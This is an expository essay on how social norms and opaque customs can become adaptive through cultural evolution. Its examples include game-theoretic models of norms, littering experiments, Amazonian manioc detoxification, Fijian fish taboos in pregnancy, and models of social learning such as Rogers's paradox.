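# Cultural evolution and the adaptive function of social norms

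## What social norms are and why rules without known reasons need explaining

Social norms are informal rules that members of a group expect one another to follow, with violations met by disapproval or punishment. Some concern serious matters such as theft and keeping promises. Others concern how close to stand to someone in conversation or how loudly to talk, two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). Every society appears to have norms, though their content varies a great deal. Cultural evolution is change over time in a population's socially learned behaviour and beliefs. Researchers who study it treat norms as one kind of socially learned trait and try to explain why some norms spread and last while others die out.

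People follow many norms without being able to give a reason for them. When an outsider asks why they keep rules about what to eat in pregnancy, what to wear to a funeral, which cousins one may marry or in what order a ritual must go, they often answer that it is the custom. Some customs turn out to be useful. Cooks in parts of the Americas traditionally mix wood ash into maize meal. The alkali in the ash releases niacin, a vitamin that the body cannot otherwise get from maize, and so protects people from pellagra, a severe deficiency disease. When researchers interviewed people who do this, they said the ash was just their custom and was not necessary. Since they did not know about the benefit, something else must explain why the ash stayed in the recipe. Other customs have no known effect, and some, such as foot-binding in China, did clear harm, so a good explanation must allow for these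 too.

### Norms, habits, conventions and laws

A norm, unlike a habit, depends on other people. Most adults brush their teeth every morning and would continue if they learned that their neighbours had stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts this example with asking for a salary that matches one's education, which nobody would do if they expected pay to depend on seniority alone.

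A norm is also different from a visible pattern of behaviour. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunters in Uganda went out alone so that they would not have to share what they killed. Later anthropologists have disputed his portrait of the Ik, but the example still illustrates the difference. The men avoided one another because the norm of sharing was still in force, and an observer who counted shared meals would have missed it.

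Conventions also depend on what others do, but anyone who expects others to follow a convention already has a selfish reason to follow it. For example, nobody will understand a person who makes up her own signs in a sign language. With a social norm this reason is usually missing, and each member would gain by breaking the rule if the rest kept it and nobody noticed. Laws are rules that officials write down, can amend on a set day and back with formal penalties, none of which a norm needs. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon has argued that norms are a difficult form of regulation because there is no simple way to change one on purpose. These categories overlap in practice. Driving on the left is a convention in structure and a law in form, and other drivers will disapprove of anyone who ignores it.

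Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, defines the difference between a convention and a norm more exactly. Suppose you and another driver meet on a narrow road. In each cell of the table, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other driver's.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
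| **You keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game. A *Nash equilibrium*, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria, one where both keep left and one where both keep right. Once a population has settled into either one, self-interest is enough to keep it there. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as equilibria of this kind.

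In a public goods game, each of *n* players holds *e* tokens and may put some number of them, *c*, into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor *m*, and all players share it equally whether they contributed or not. A player's payoff is *e* − *c* + (*m*/*n*) × (the sum of all contributions), with *m* greater than 1 but smaller than *n*. Suppose four players hold ten tokens each, the pot doubles, and each player gives everything or nothing. Your payoff then depends on how many of the other three contribute, as follows.

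| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You contribute** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| **You keep your tokens** | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

In every column, a player earns five more by keeping the tokens than by contributing them. The only equilibrium is therefore that nobody contributes and everyone ends with 10, although all four would have had 20 if all had contributed. Shared irrigation, defence and fishing grounds can pose the same kind of problem.

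The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has argued that a norm turns a game of this kind into a coordination game. On her account, people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. They may respond to that expectation because they could be punished for a breach or because they accept it as legitimate. Suppose, in the example, that a player who keeps her tokens while the other three contribute loses goodwill worth 8 tokens to her. Keeping her tokens now brings her 17 and contributing brings her 20, so universal contribution has become an equilibrium. Universal keeping is still an equilibrium too, because when nobody contributes, nobody expects contributions, and a player who keeps her tokens loses no goodwill.

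So the same four people, with the same tokens, can end up with 10 each or 20 each, depending on what they expect of one another. Bicchieri's analysis shows why either outcome would last once it was in place, but not how a group arrives at the expectations that support one rather than the other, a limit acknowledged in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms. Theories of cultural evolution are attempts to answer that historical question.

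### What people do and what they approve of

Bicchieri's two conditions correspond roughly to two senses of "norm" that psychologists distinguish. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). A descriptive norm influences people by giving them evidence, since something everyone does is probably sensible. An injunctive norm works through the prospect of approval and blame. A descriptive norm is not a social norm in the full sense, because it can exist without anyone minding when someone departs from it.

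Injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of, can conflict with descriptive norms, which concern what people do. Littering is a useful example because nearly everyone disapproves of it. In their first experiment, Cialdini and colleagues watched 139 people return to their cars in a hospital garage and find a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. The researchers had either cleaned the garage floor or strewn it with rubbish. In the littered garage, 41 per cent of people dropped the handbill, compared with 11 per cent in the clean one. The injunctive norm was presumably the same in both conditions, but the state of the floor gave people different evidence about how others behaved.

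People may simply litter more on a dirty floor because one more piece of paper does less damage there. To rule out this simpler explanation, the researchers had an accomplice drop a handbill in front of some of the subjects. They reasoned that in a clean garage this would draw attention to how clean everyone else had left the place, and so reduce littering. Littering fell from 14 to 6 per cent in the clean garage and rose from 32 to 54 per cent in the dirty one. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither change was significant by itself. In a second experiment, with 358 visitors to an amusement park, 18 per cent littered on a clean path and 10 per cent on a path with a single handbill on it, a difference that could also have been due to chance. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text from a network that promotes reproducible research, a 2021 replication confirmed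 that the state of the surroundings matters but found that even one piece of litter can lead people to drop more. The effect of the surroundings looks solid, but the claim about attention, which was meant to rule out the simpler explanation, does not.

### Motive and function

A person's motive for following a norm is whatever moves her to do it, such as fear of gossip, respect for her grandmother, belief that a spirit is watching, or a feeling that it is right. The adaptive function of a norm is the effect that explains why it spread or persisted, whether or not anyone intends that effect or knows about it. The cook adds ash because that is the custom. She can't say whether the custom has an adaptive function, or what it is, because that depends on the custom's history.

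A practice can have useful effects that are not its function in this sense. Ash also softens maize hulls and makes the kernels easier to grind. If cooks kept using it for that reason alone, protection from pellagra was a by-product. If instead the practice lasted because households that used ash stayed healthier, and other households copied them or died out, protection is its function. The benefit is the same in both histories, so only evidence about how the practice spread could distinguish them.

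Older functionalist accounts in social science tended to describe a norm's benefits without explaining how it arose. The economist George Akerlof, for example, analysed sharecropping as an efficient arrangement. A flat wage gives the worker no reason to do more than the minimum, whereas a share of the crop rewards effort and so raises production. That may well be true, but it does not explain why anyone adopted sharecropping. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that the goal a norm appears to serve is usually not the reason it emerged. Critics of functionalism add that many norms are inefficient or harmful, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities, and that a norm's existence is no evidence that it has a purpose. These objections are sound against any argument that explains a norm's existence by its usefulness alone. They lose their force if someone can identify a process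 by which a norm's effects change its chances of survival.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, list three requirements for evolution by selection: individuals vary, they pass their variations on, and some variants are more likely than others to survive and spread. Genes meet these requirements, but the requirements are not specific to genes. Culture is inherited through social learning, which means acquiring behaviour by observing or being taught by others rather than by trial and error.

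In their illustration, a young hunter wants to know how long to make his arrows. He picks the three most successful hunters he knows and averages the lengths of their arrows. If theirs measure 70, 74 and 78 centimetres, he cuts his at 74. He has inherited a length rather than working it out himself, and he has selected by ignoring everyone else's arrows. Copying is imprecise and hunting luck fluctuates, so lengths keep varying. If there is a best length and everyone learns this way, the population will under many conditions converge on it, even though no one has weighed the advantages and disadvantages of different lengths or knows any aerodynamics.

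Campbell (1975), in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, pointed out that the physical world does much of the selecting among tools and weapons such as arrows, and a better design may be obvious. Nobody can see in the same way that one marriage rule is better than another. For moral rules and forms of organisation, he thought, one has to make a plausible case for selection among whole social systems, through conquest, conversion or the borrowing of customs from groups that appear to prosper. He granted that borrowing can go wrong, because apparent success is only a proxy for whatever made the group succeed. On his account, a process that passes on rules nobody understands cannot sort them, so it must keep useless and harmful rules along with useful ones.

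Cultural and genetic evolution differ in ways that matter for norms. Human genes pass only from parents to children, while culture also passes from unrelated elders and between peers, and learning from peers speeds up change (Mesoudi, 2024, *Cultural Evolution*). People choose whom to copy. They also deliberately alter what they have learned, so new variants are not blind in the way that genetic mutations are. Buskes (2013) discusses this "guided variation" as a standard objection to the whole approach, but argues that the process remains essentially Darwinian. Culture also need not come in discrete units that make copies of themselves. For example, an arrow whose design averages several others is not a copy of any of them.

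Some critics think these differences make an evolutionary account of culture unworkable. Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued in 1999 that culture has no real counterpart of reproduction or natural selection, and that forcing it into an evolutionary scheme leaves out social power and the histories of particular groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reports that the usual reply is more modest: most researchers in the field do not believe in gene-like units of culture, and say only that tracking who learns what from whom can explain how common a trait is. But if people spread a custom because they judge it good, and their judgement depends on their history, then "selection" may be a new word for what historians already describe. The evolutionary account can add the most where people are unaware of the relevant effect, as with the niacin in the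 maize.

Because culture can spread outside the family, we need to specify whom a norm is adaptive for. A taboo on a poisonous plant benefits anyone who follows it. A norm of contributing to the common pot costs each contributor five tokens in the game above, but a group with the norm ends up with twice as much as a group without it. A rule that reserves the best land for chiefs benefits the chiefs, who may also enforce it.

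A norm can even spread while everyone who holds it leaves fewer descendants. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman applied their theory to the falling birth rate among Italian women. If daughters learned their ideas about family size only from their mothers, a preference for few children would tend to dwindle, since the women who held it would have fewer daughters to teach. Once women also learn from people other than their parents, the preference can spread even though it lowers the fitness of those who adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cultural evolution treats this possibility as a major departure from traditional Darwinian models. Whether a norm is adaptive in this sense is a separate question from whether it is good for people. The women may have been much better off with smaller families, and a norm that helps a group conquer its neighbours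 may make most people's lives worse.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that inherited rules may hold more wisdom than the people who follow them is much older than the theory of cultural evolution. Edmund Burke, writing against the French revolutionaries in 1790, argued that each person's own stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over ages. In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek added an explanation of how rules of conduct spread. He argued that the groups that practised them prospered and grew, even though nobody had designed the rules or knew what they were for.

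Evolutionary accounts of society had meanwhile fallen out of favour, partly because they were associated with eugenics and partly because people took them to imply progress through fixed stages. Campbell was trying to revive them when he addressed the American Psychological Association as its president in August 1975. He told his colleagues that they were more hostile to traditional morality than their science justified, since social evolution could produce "a tradition wiser than any of the persons transmitting it". He also called the address "quasi-scientific speculation" and warned that such wisdom is always about past worlds. He lacked a worked-out theory of transmission. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman supplied mathematical models of it in 1981, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson extended them in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), which contains 38 models, many of them showing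 how biases in learning change what a population believes and does. Ethnographers and experimenters then began to test the assumptions. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) brought the work to general readers, with cases such as the laborious detoxification of manioc and the food taboos of pregnant women in Fiji.

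## How practices can become useful without anyone understanding them

A practice is causally opaque when the people who use it cannot see how, or whether, its steps produce their effect. The cooks who add ash to maize, for example, know the recipe but not what it does to niacin. Opacity can be partial. Someone may know that a step matters without knowing why, or understand three steps of a procedure and follow the fourth because her mother did. If users understand a practice well enough to have designed it, their reasoning could explain its origin. Theorists of cultural evolution claim that populations also build up practices that no member could have designed.

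### How copying can improve a design

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, illustrate the process with a bow. You notice that your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. It is also thicker, tapers less and has its sinew attached with a different plait. You copy all three features, although only the plait increases the range. The other two changes do little harm, and the useful one has spread. Later someone combines this plait with the limb shape used by the best bow maker in another community. The resulting bow may be better than any that people owned before, even though nobody has invented anything.

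A small random change to the length or width of a fairly good bow is about as likely to improve it as to spoil it, but a large one will nearly always spoil it. Improving an inherited bow is therefore much easier than designing one from scratch. A person who cannot learn from others has to start from scratch, and her improvements are lost when she dies.

Real cases mix this process with deliberate thought. Inuit hunters in West Greenland could not at first shoot from their kayaks, because the boat veered off course before they could aim a gun. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak. When that didn't work, he fastened a partly submerged board to the stern to imitate a ship's rudder. The board was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied him anyway, making crude versions that they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment.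 This accidentally made the boards work, and fifty years of small changes produced the modern kayak keel.

Selective copying can make a rare practice common. Let *p* be the share of households that follow the practice, and suppose that learners are 1 + *s* times as likely to copy a household that follows it as one that does not. After one round of copying, the share is *p*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *sp*). If one household in ten follows the practice and *s* is 0.2, the share rises to 11.8 per cent after the first round and about 90 per cent after 24 rounds. A useful practice spreads this way only if its benefit shows in something that affects whom learners copy, such as health or the number of surviving children.

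Boyd and colleagues also cite a loss of technology as evidence that individuals cannot work out such designs on their own. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, although people remembered all three and char were plentiful in the streams. They started using the tools again as soon as migrants from Baffin Island arrived around 1862. This is good evidence that intelligent people in need could not reinvent a kayak. It is weaker evidence that kayak makers did not understand the design, because those who had known how to build kayaks were dead and may have understood them well.

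### Manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root domesticated in South America. Many varieties are poisonous. Their cells keep linamarin, a compound that releases cyanide, in a separate compartment from the enzyme that breaks it down. According to *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*, pounding or crushing the root ruptures these compartments and brings the two together. How much poison a cook removes depends on which steps she uses, their order and often how long she waits.

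The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live mainly on poisonous varieties of manioc. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich draws on fieldwork by the anthropologist Darna Dufour to describe how they prepare it. Women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch to stand for about two days before baking them into bread. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day. Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide and found that it fell at each stage until only a negligible amount remained.

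*Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports measurements of dry flour from Brazilian flour making. These give an idea of the quantities of cyanide involved, though the method is different.

| Stage | Total cyanide (mg per kg) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Raw root | 160 | 100% |
| After grinding | 149 | 93% |
| After pressing | 68 | 43% |
| After roasting | 5 | 3% |

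Grinding hardly lowers the total, but it exposes the linamarin to the enzyme. Someone who judged each step by its immediate result could easily drop the wrong one. In a second method, which uses water, the total fell from 297 to 64 milligrams as the manioc fermented and rested in a pool.

Henrich argues that people keep the last steps because they trust custom over their own experience. A large dose of cyanide makes people violently ill soon after a meal, so anyone can connect the two. But a small dose taken daily for years can cause goitre, a swelling of the neck, or damage the nerves. On his account, a woman who stopped once the bitterness had gone would save days of waiting and notice nothing wrong. She also could not learn from other people's mistakes, because the full method works and she would rarely if ever have seen a case of poisoning. Even if cases were common, it would be hard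 to trace a swollen neck to bread eaten over many years.

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Olivier Morin doubt this. They point out that the early steps are the laborious ones and have obvious benefits: the food stops being bitter and stops making people sick. The last step is only a wait. They wrote to Dufour to ask whether it affected the taste. She replied that fermentation gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer, and that people often commented on how well a woman made hers. She called the last steps "costly in time, but not effort." Cooks therefore have a reason they understand for waiting two days, which is that the bread is better.

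Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may like sour bread because they grew up with it, and they suggest offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. A learned taste would not be unusual. Infants dislike chilli, but Boyd and colleagues note that people learn from those around them to enjoy the burn. As with the ash in maize, the custom may have lasted because it benefits health, or the health benefit may be only a by-product, in this case of a preference for sour bread. To tell which, someone would have to look for communities where the better-tasting method is not the safer one, and see which method people keep.

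Growers know a good deal about their manioc. The Malawian farmers in *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels* divide their varieties into "bitter" and "cool" and associate bitterness with danger. *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour 2002) reports that the Tukanoans plant mainly high-cyanide manioc even though they have low-cyanide varieties available. Higher yields may explain the preference, according to *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, and the women choose a variety mainly for the food they intend to make from it. So the lack of understanding that Henrich's argument requires applies only to the small amount of poison that remains after the bitterness has gone.

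How much the processing contributes to health is also uncertain. Konzo, an irreversible paralysis of the legs caused by too much cyanide and too little protein, occurs in African regions that depend on manioc but is virtually unknown in Amazonia. The crop reached Africa about four centuries ago, while Amazonians probably domesticated it more than 8,000 years ago. Amazonians have had far longer to refine their methods, but also longer to evolve some biological tolerance of cyanide, and differences in diet could matter too. The contrast between the continents therefore cannot show how much illness the Tukanoan method prevents. The chemical measurements still leave little doubt that the method removes cyanide.

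### The Fijian taboos

*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) has better data on both a custom's benefit and how people learn it. The researchers worked in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people get most of their protein from reef fish. Some of these fish carry ciguatera toxins. Microscopic organisms on the reef produce the toxins, which build up along the food chain and reach dangerous levels mostly in large predators. Victims suffer diarrhoea, aching joints and a burning feeling when cool water touches their skin. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. Of 60 randomly chosen adults, 58 per cent remembered at least one episode of poisoning. Only a laboratory test can identify a toxic fish, and most fish of the risky species are harmless, so villagers eat them regularly.

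Women give up some of these fish when they are pregnant. The researchers read a list of 17 foods to 70 mothers and asked which were taboo in pregnancy. About nine in ten or more named rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle, all of which can be poisonous. Red snapper, also notorious for carrying toxins, was not on the list, but most women had already mentioned it without prompting. Fewer than 5 per cent named fruit, yams or cassava. Fewer women considered shark and turtle taboo while breastfeeding than during pregnancy, with shark falling from 87 to 52 per cent and turtle from 90 to 30. Shark and turtle are the least toxic of the five, and the researchers suggest that nursing mothers have more reason to eat them because they need more food. They admit that they thought of this explanation after seeing the data.

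To find out whether the taboos work, researchers asked 75 women, who had been pregnant 269 times in total, to recall when they had fish poisoning.

| Period of life | Episodes per woman per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor nursing | 0.070 | – |
| Whole of pregnancy | 0.043 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% |

Henrich and Henrich summarise the effect as a reduction of 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent during breastfeeding. The first figure covers the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, which exclude the early months when nausea puts many women off all fish. The differences are statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not prove the taboos are the cause. Almost every woman keeps the taboos, so there was no comparison group of women who ignored them. Women may also change other habits when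 they have a baby to protect. A general loss of interest in fish is an unlikely explanation, at least for nursing mothers, who reported craving it.

*Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) reports what the women said about the taboos. They agreed that the forbidden fish were bad for the baby but disagreed about how. Some said that shark might give it rough skin, or that moray eel might give it smelly joints. Many did not know what would happen, and some thought nothing would. Most expected the community to be angry with a woman who broke a taboo and to advise or scold her, but no one mentioned a harsher penalty. About two thirds of mothers could name a case or two in which a forbidden fish had hurt a child, but many were retelling the same few incidents, and most of the species had no stories about them. The women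 could not have worked out which fish to avoid from so little evidence.

The villagers do understand some of the danger, however. They have a category of "poison fish", *ika gaga*, which includes moray eel, barracuda, red snapper and rock cod. A pregnant woman who refuses barracuda knows that it sometimes makes people ill, so she has a reason to be careful besides custom. Sharks and turtles are a better example of a taboo that people follow without understanding it, because villagers forbid them in pregnancy but do not class them as poison fish. Some women use a rule of thumb that covers both groups, which is to avoid any fish so big that they have to slice it with a bush knife. Since the toxins concentrate in large predators, size is a reasonable guide to danger, even for someone who knows nothing about food chains.

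Nearly all the women had learned the taboos from other people. Across the three villages, 77 per cent mentioned their mothers, 61 per cent their grandmothers and 37 per cent their mothers-in-law. Only 4 per cent mentioned direct experience, and none gave it as their only source. In two of the villages, 23 per cent also named *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" respected for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth, and 31 per cent named other elders. When the researchers asked everyone over seven in those two villages who the wise women were, one person received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as anyone else. Older women and those with a reputation for knowing medicinal plants received more nominations.

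Henrich and Henrich interpret this as the pattern to expect once selective copying has brought a custom close to its best form. Most girls can then learn from their families, because nearly everyone follows the same rules. But if girls copied only their mothers, small errors would accumulate over the generations. A minority who check what they know against an admired outsider can be enough to correct these errors, provided that the outsider's rules are better. The study measures whom people respect, but it does not test whether the wise women's lists of forbidden fish are more accurate than other women's.

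The third village, Bukama, fits less well. No one there mentioned wise women, and only 8 per cent mentioned elders, but the women kept much the same taboos. About three quarters of the adults worked at a luxury hotel that had opened in 1992, and the researchers suggest that money and business had replaced traditional knowledge as sources of prestige. If they are right, Bukama's taboos should drift away from the toxic species over the next few generations, and checking whether this happens would test the theory. The present evidence shows how people pass the taboos on today, but we probably can't find out how they began. In the 1930s an ethnographer at the other end of the archipelago had already recorded pregnancy taboos on turtles and moray eels, under almost the same Fijian name.

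The supplement also contains a simple model of how such a list could form. Suppose there are twenty foods besides the staple, ten good and ten bad. Each good food a woman eats slightly raises her chance of being copied, and each bad one slightly lowers it. Over the generations the population should come to eat the good foods and avoid the bad ones, with the most mistakes about foods that make little difference. The women did make such mistakes. In pregnancy 37 per cent avoided octopus and 19 per cent avoided freshwater eel, which is not toxic. The researchers think that some women had heard conflicting advice about the eel and wrongly generalised from the moray, which villagers consider similar. In support of this, women who avoided freshwater eel agreed with the majority on 87 per cent of the other foods, compared with 93 per cent for the other women.

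### Experiments and interviews about understanding

Fieldworkers cannot watch a tradition develop from its beginning, but Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi did so in a laboratory in 2019, using a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and participants tried to make it go faster by sliding the weights in or out. Moving the weights close to the hub helps because it makes the wheel easier to set turning, and a well-placed imbalance helps by giving it a push at the start. Participants worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. Everyone after the first person in a chain began by seeing the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds.

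The wheels became faster along the chains. Derex and colleagues also showed participants pairs of wheels and asked them to predict which would win. The last people in the chains predicted no better than the first, although their wheels were much faster. In a second set of chains, participants could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked for the next person. Sharing theories improved neither the wheels' speed nor the predictions overall. The theories tended to cover only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory concentrated on that effect and neglected the other.

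One objection is that the task left too little for reasoning to do. Participants had only four weights to move, every attempt produced an exact speed within seconds, and a bad choice did almost no harm. Under such conditions, anyone can improve a wheel by keeping what worked and altering it slightly. A bow maker who shaves off too much wood ruins the bow, and so has good reason to think first. François Osiurak and colleagues partly replicated the experiment in 2021 and found that both understanding and speed improved along the chains. One sound demonstration is enough to show that designs *can* improve without understanding, so the conflict between the two results matters more for claims about how designs usually improve.

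In a 2021 study, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed Hadza men in northern Tanzania, who hunt with powerful bows they make themselves. The researchers asked how various features of a bow affect its performance and compared the answers with what engineers know. The men understood some of the relationships but not others, which fits poorly with both the view that makers must understand a good design and the view that they copy it blindly. In 2011, Boyd and colleagues had accepted that people may pass on some causal knowledge along with a technique, but denied that the technique depends on it. Interviews with living bow makers cannot settle whether the technique depends on such knowledge, because the men who first shaped the design may have known more or less than their descendants.

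### How common such practices are

In their 2017 review of *The Secret of Our Success*, Ellen Clarke and Cecilia Heyes criticised Henrich's selection of examples. A writer who looks for customs that are both useful and mysterious will find some, however rare they are. The examples may also look weaker on inspection. For instance, the use of spices in hot countries was long a favourite example of a custom that protects people from germs in food without their knowing it. In 2021, Lindell Bromham and colleagues analysed tens of thousands of recipes from around the world and found little evidence that spice use is an adaptation to the risk of infection.

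Food taboos vary just as much. The rural Cambodian women in *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit* gave their own health as the reason for 69 per cent of the foods they avoided around childbirth, and tradition for only 4 per cent. Their medical reasons may still be wrong, so asking people for their reasons is a poor way to measure their understanding. How a taboo is passed on doesn't show whether it is useful either. In Indonesia's Komodo District, mothers hand down taboos that, according to *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*, keep nutritious seafood from nursing women.

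The wheel experiment supports the claim that a design can improve without its makers understanding it any better, and the list of Fijian taboos probably does protect people who could not have justified each item. But no one has measured what share of real traditions arose this way, and the cases here were not sampled in a way that would allow an estimate. Researchers would have to sample a society's customs without regard to whether they seem useful, measure the effects of each, and find out what its users know about it.

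## When copying others pays

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) showed that a species that copies does not necessarily do better than one whose members each learn alone, even though copying spares individuals the time and danger of finding things out for themselves.

### Why copying alone does not help

Rogers imagined an animal, the "snerdwump", that lives in a changing environment and comes in two types. Individual learners find out for themselves which behaviour currently works, which takes energy or involves risk. Copiers avoid this by doing what a randomly chosen member of the previous generation did, but that behaviour may be out of date. Offspring inherit their parent's type, and the type that does better leaves more offspring.

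Suppose the right behaviour has a payoff of 1 and the wrong one has a payoff of 0. Learning reduces the payoff by 0.4, while copying doesn't reduce it. In each generation, the environment has a one in ten chance of changing and making all existing behaviour wrong. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, so their payoff is 0.6. A copier's average payoff equals the chance that the behaviour she copies still works.

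The online tutorial *Model 18* shows how to work out the result. Let *s* be the share of copiers and *c* the share of the population that behaves correctly. All individual learners behave correctly, and so do copiers who copied a correct behaviour that has not gone out of date. In the long run, *c* = (1 − *s*) + 0.9*sc*, which gives *c* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − 0.9*s*). A copier's average payoff is 0.9*c*.

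| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 83% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The first copiers do very well because nearly everyone they copy has checked the environment. As copiers spread, they increasingly copy one another and their information gets older. They keep spreading until they make up five sixths of the population, when a copied behaviour is right only 60 per cent of the time. Beyond that point, individual learners do better and increase again. The population therefore settles at an average of 0.6, the same as if nobody copied. If only half the population copied, the average would be 0.71, but copiers would still do better than individual learners and so keep spreading. Boyd and colleagues describe this kind of copying as free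 riding, because copiers use information without producing any.

Researchers call this result Rogers's paradox because it conflicts with the common assumption that culture explains the success of the human species. Rogers concluded that whatever makes human culture useful must be something his model left out, and he listed four candidates. In the model, successful snerdwumps are no more likely than others to be copied, learners have no bias towards beneficial behaviour, they never improve what they have copied, and they do not choose how to learn according to the quality of the information available. He also warned that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, because in it the benefit of a behaviour does not depend on how many others do it. That may be true of a fishing method, but it is false of most norms.

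### Copying first and checking afterwards

A snerdwump either copies others or learns for itself, whereas people can do both. A critical learner copies first and learns for herself only if the copied behaviour fails. Boyd and Richerson proposed this strategy in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, and Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) later named and analysed it in *Critical social learning*.

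In the example, she always ends up with the right behaviour and loses the 0.4 only when the copied behaviour fails. If a share *q* of the people she might copy are doing what now works, her average payoff is 1 − 0.4(1 − *q*). In Rogers's mixed population *q* is 0.6, so she earns 0.84 while everyone else earns 0.6, and her type spreads. Once everyone learns this way, *q* rises to 0.9 and the average payoff to 0.96. Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy is stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often or copying lowers payoffs much more than individual learning does.

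People can also decide in advance when to copy. Boyd and colleagues give the example of a hunter who happens to see how the colour and texture of ice relate to its stability on windy days. He can trust that observation, while hunters without such clear evidence do better to copy others. In their models, this selectivity raises the average fitness of the population.

Kameda and Nakanishi, in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, tested whether people do better when they can copy others. Over 60 rounds, 300 Japanese students guessed which of two nests a rabbit was in, earning 30 yen for each correct guess. The rabbit moved in a fifth of the rounds. Students could use a search machine, which by itself led to correct guesses 67 per cent of the time. It was free for some students and cost others 15 yen a use. Some students worked alone, while others saw three group members'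 guesses from the previous round.

The students who could see others' guesses earned more on average, but they did not find the rabbit more often. Where searching cost money, they earned more because they bought fewer searches, not because they judged better. Even this advantage is more than Rogers's model predicts, because copiers' savings in his model disappear at equilibrium.

The benefit of checking is less certain for practices that people improve over generations. *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning* (Ehn and Laland, 2012) models a solution with many levels, such as an axe that begins as a rock and later gains a sharpened edge and a handle. If each level adds the same benefit, a learner has no reason to stop at a solution that is good enough, and critical learning is not stable. A learner does better to copy first and then always try to improve the result.

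### When nobody can tell that a copy has failed

Critical learning depends on noticing failure. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) explicitly assume that learners can tell when a behaviour does not suit the environment, even though they do not know which one would. This assumption may be false for causally opaque practices. A Tukanoan cook whose manioc still contains a little cyanide notices nothing that would prompt her to experiment.

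Let *d* be the chance that a learner notices a failed copy. Her average payoff becomes *q* + 0.6*d*(1 − *q*). This equals the critical learner's payoff if she always notices, and falls to *q*, as for Rogers's copiers, if she never does. In the example, a population that copies first does better than one of individual learners only if its members notice more than one failed copy in seven. At exactly one in seven, 56 per cent of copies are right, and relearning raises the average payoff from 0.56 to 0.6.

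Opacity also makes individual learning harder, because someone who cannot see whether a practice works cannot find a better one by trial and error. She can only copy the whole practice or guess which parts to leave out. The argument for copying every step is that leaving one out could lose the whole benefit. Suppose that benefit is 1, a step takes effort worth 0.02, and omitting the step has a 5 per cent chance of losing the benefit. Keeping the step avoids an expected loss of 0.05, which is more than the effort it takes, so she should keep it even though it is probably useless.

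The argument assumes that the practice is worth preserving, but exact copying preserves bad recipes as well as good ones, so the good ones have to come from something else. In the mathematical model in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020), accurate copying evolves when traits are complex and learning takes little effort, but also when individual learning is abundant.

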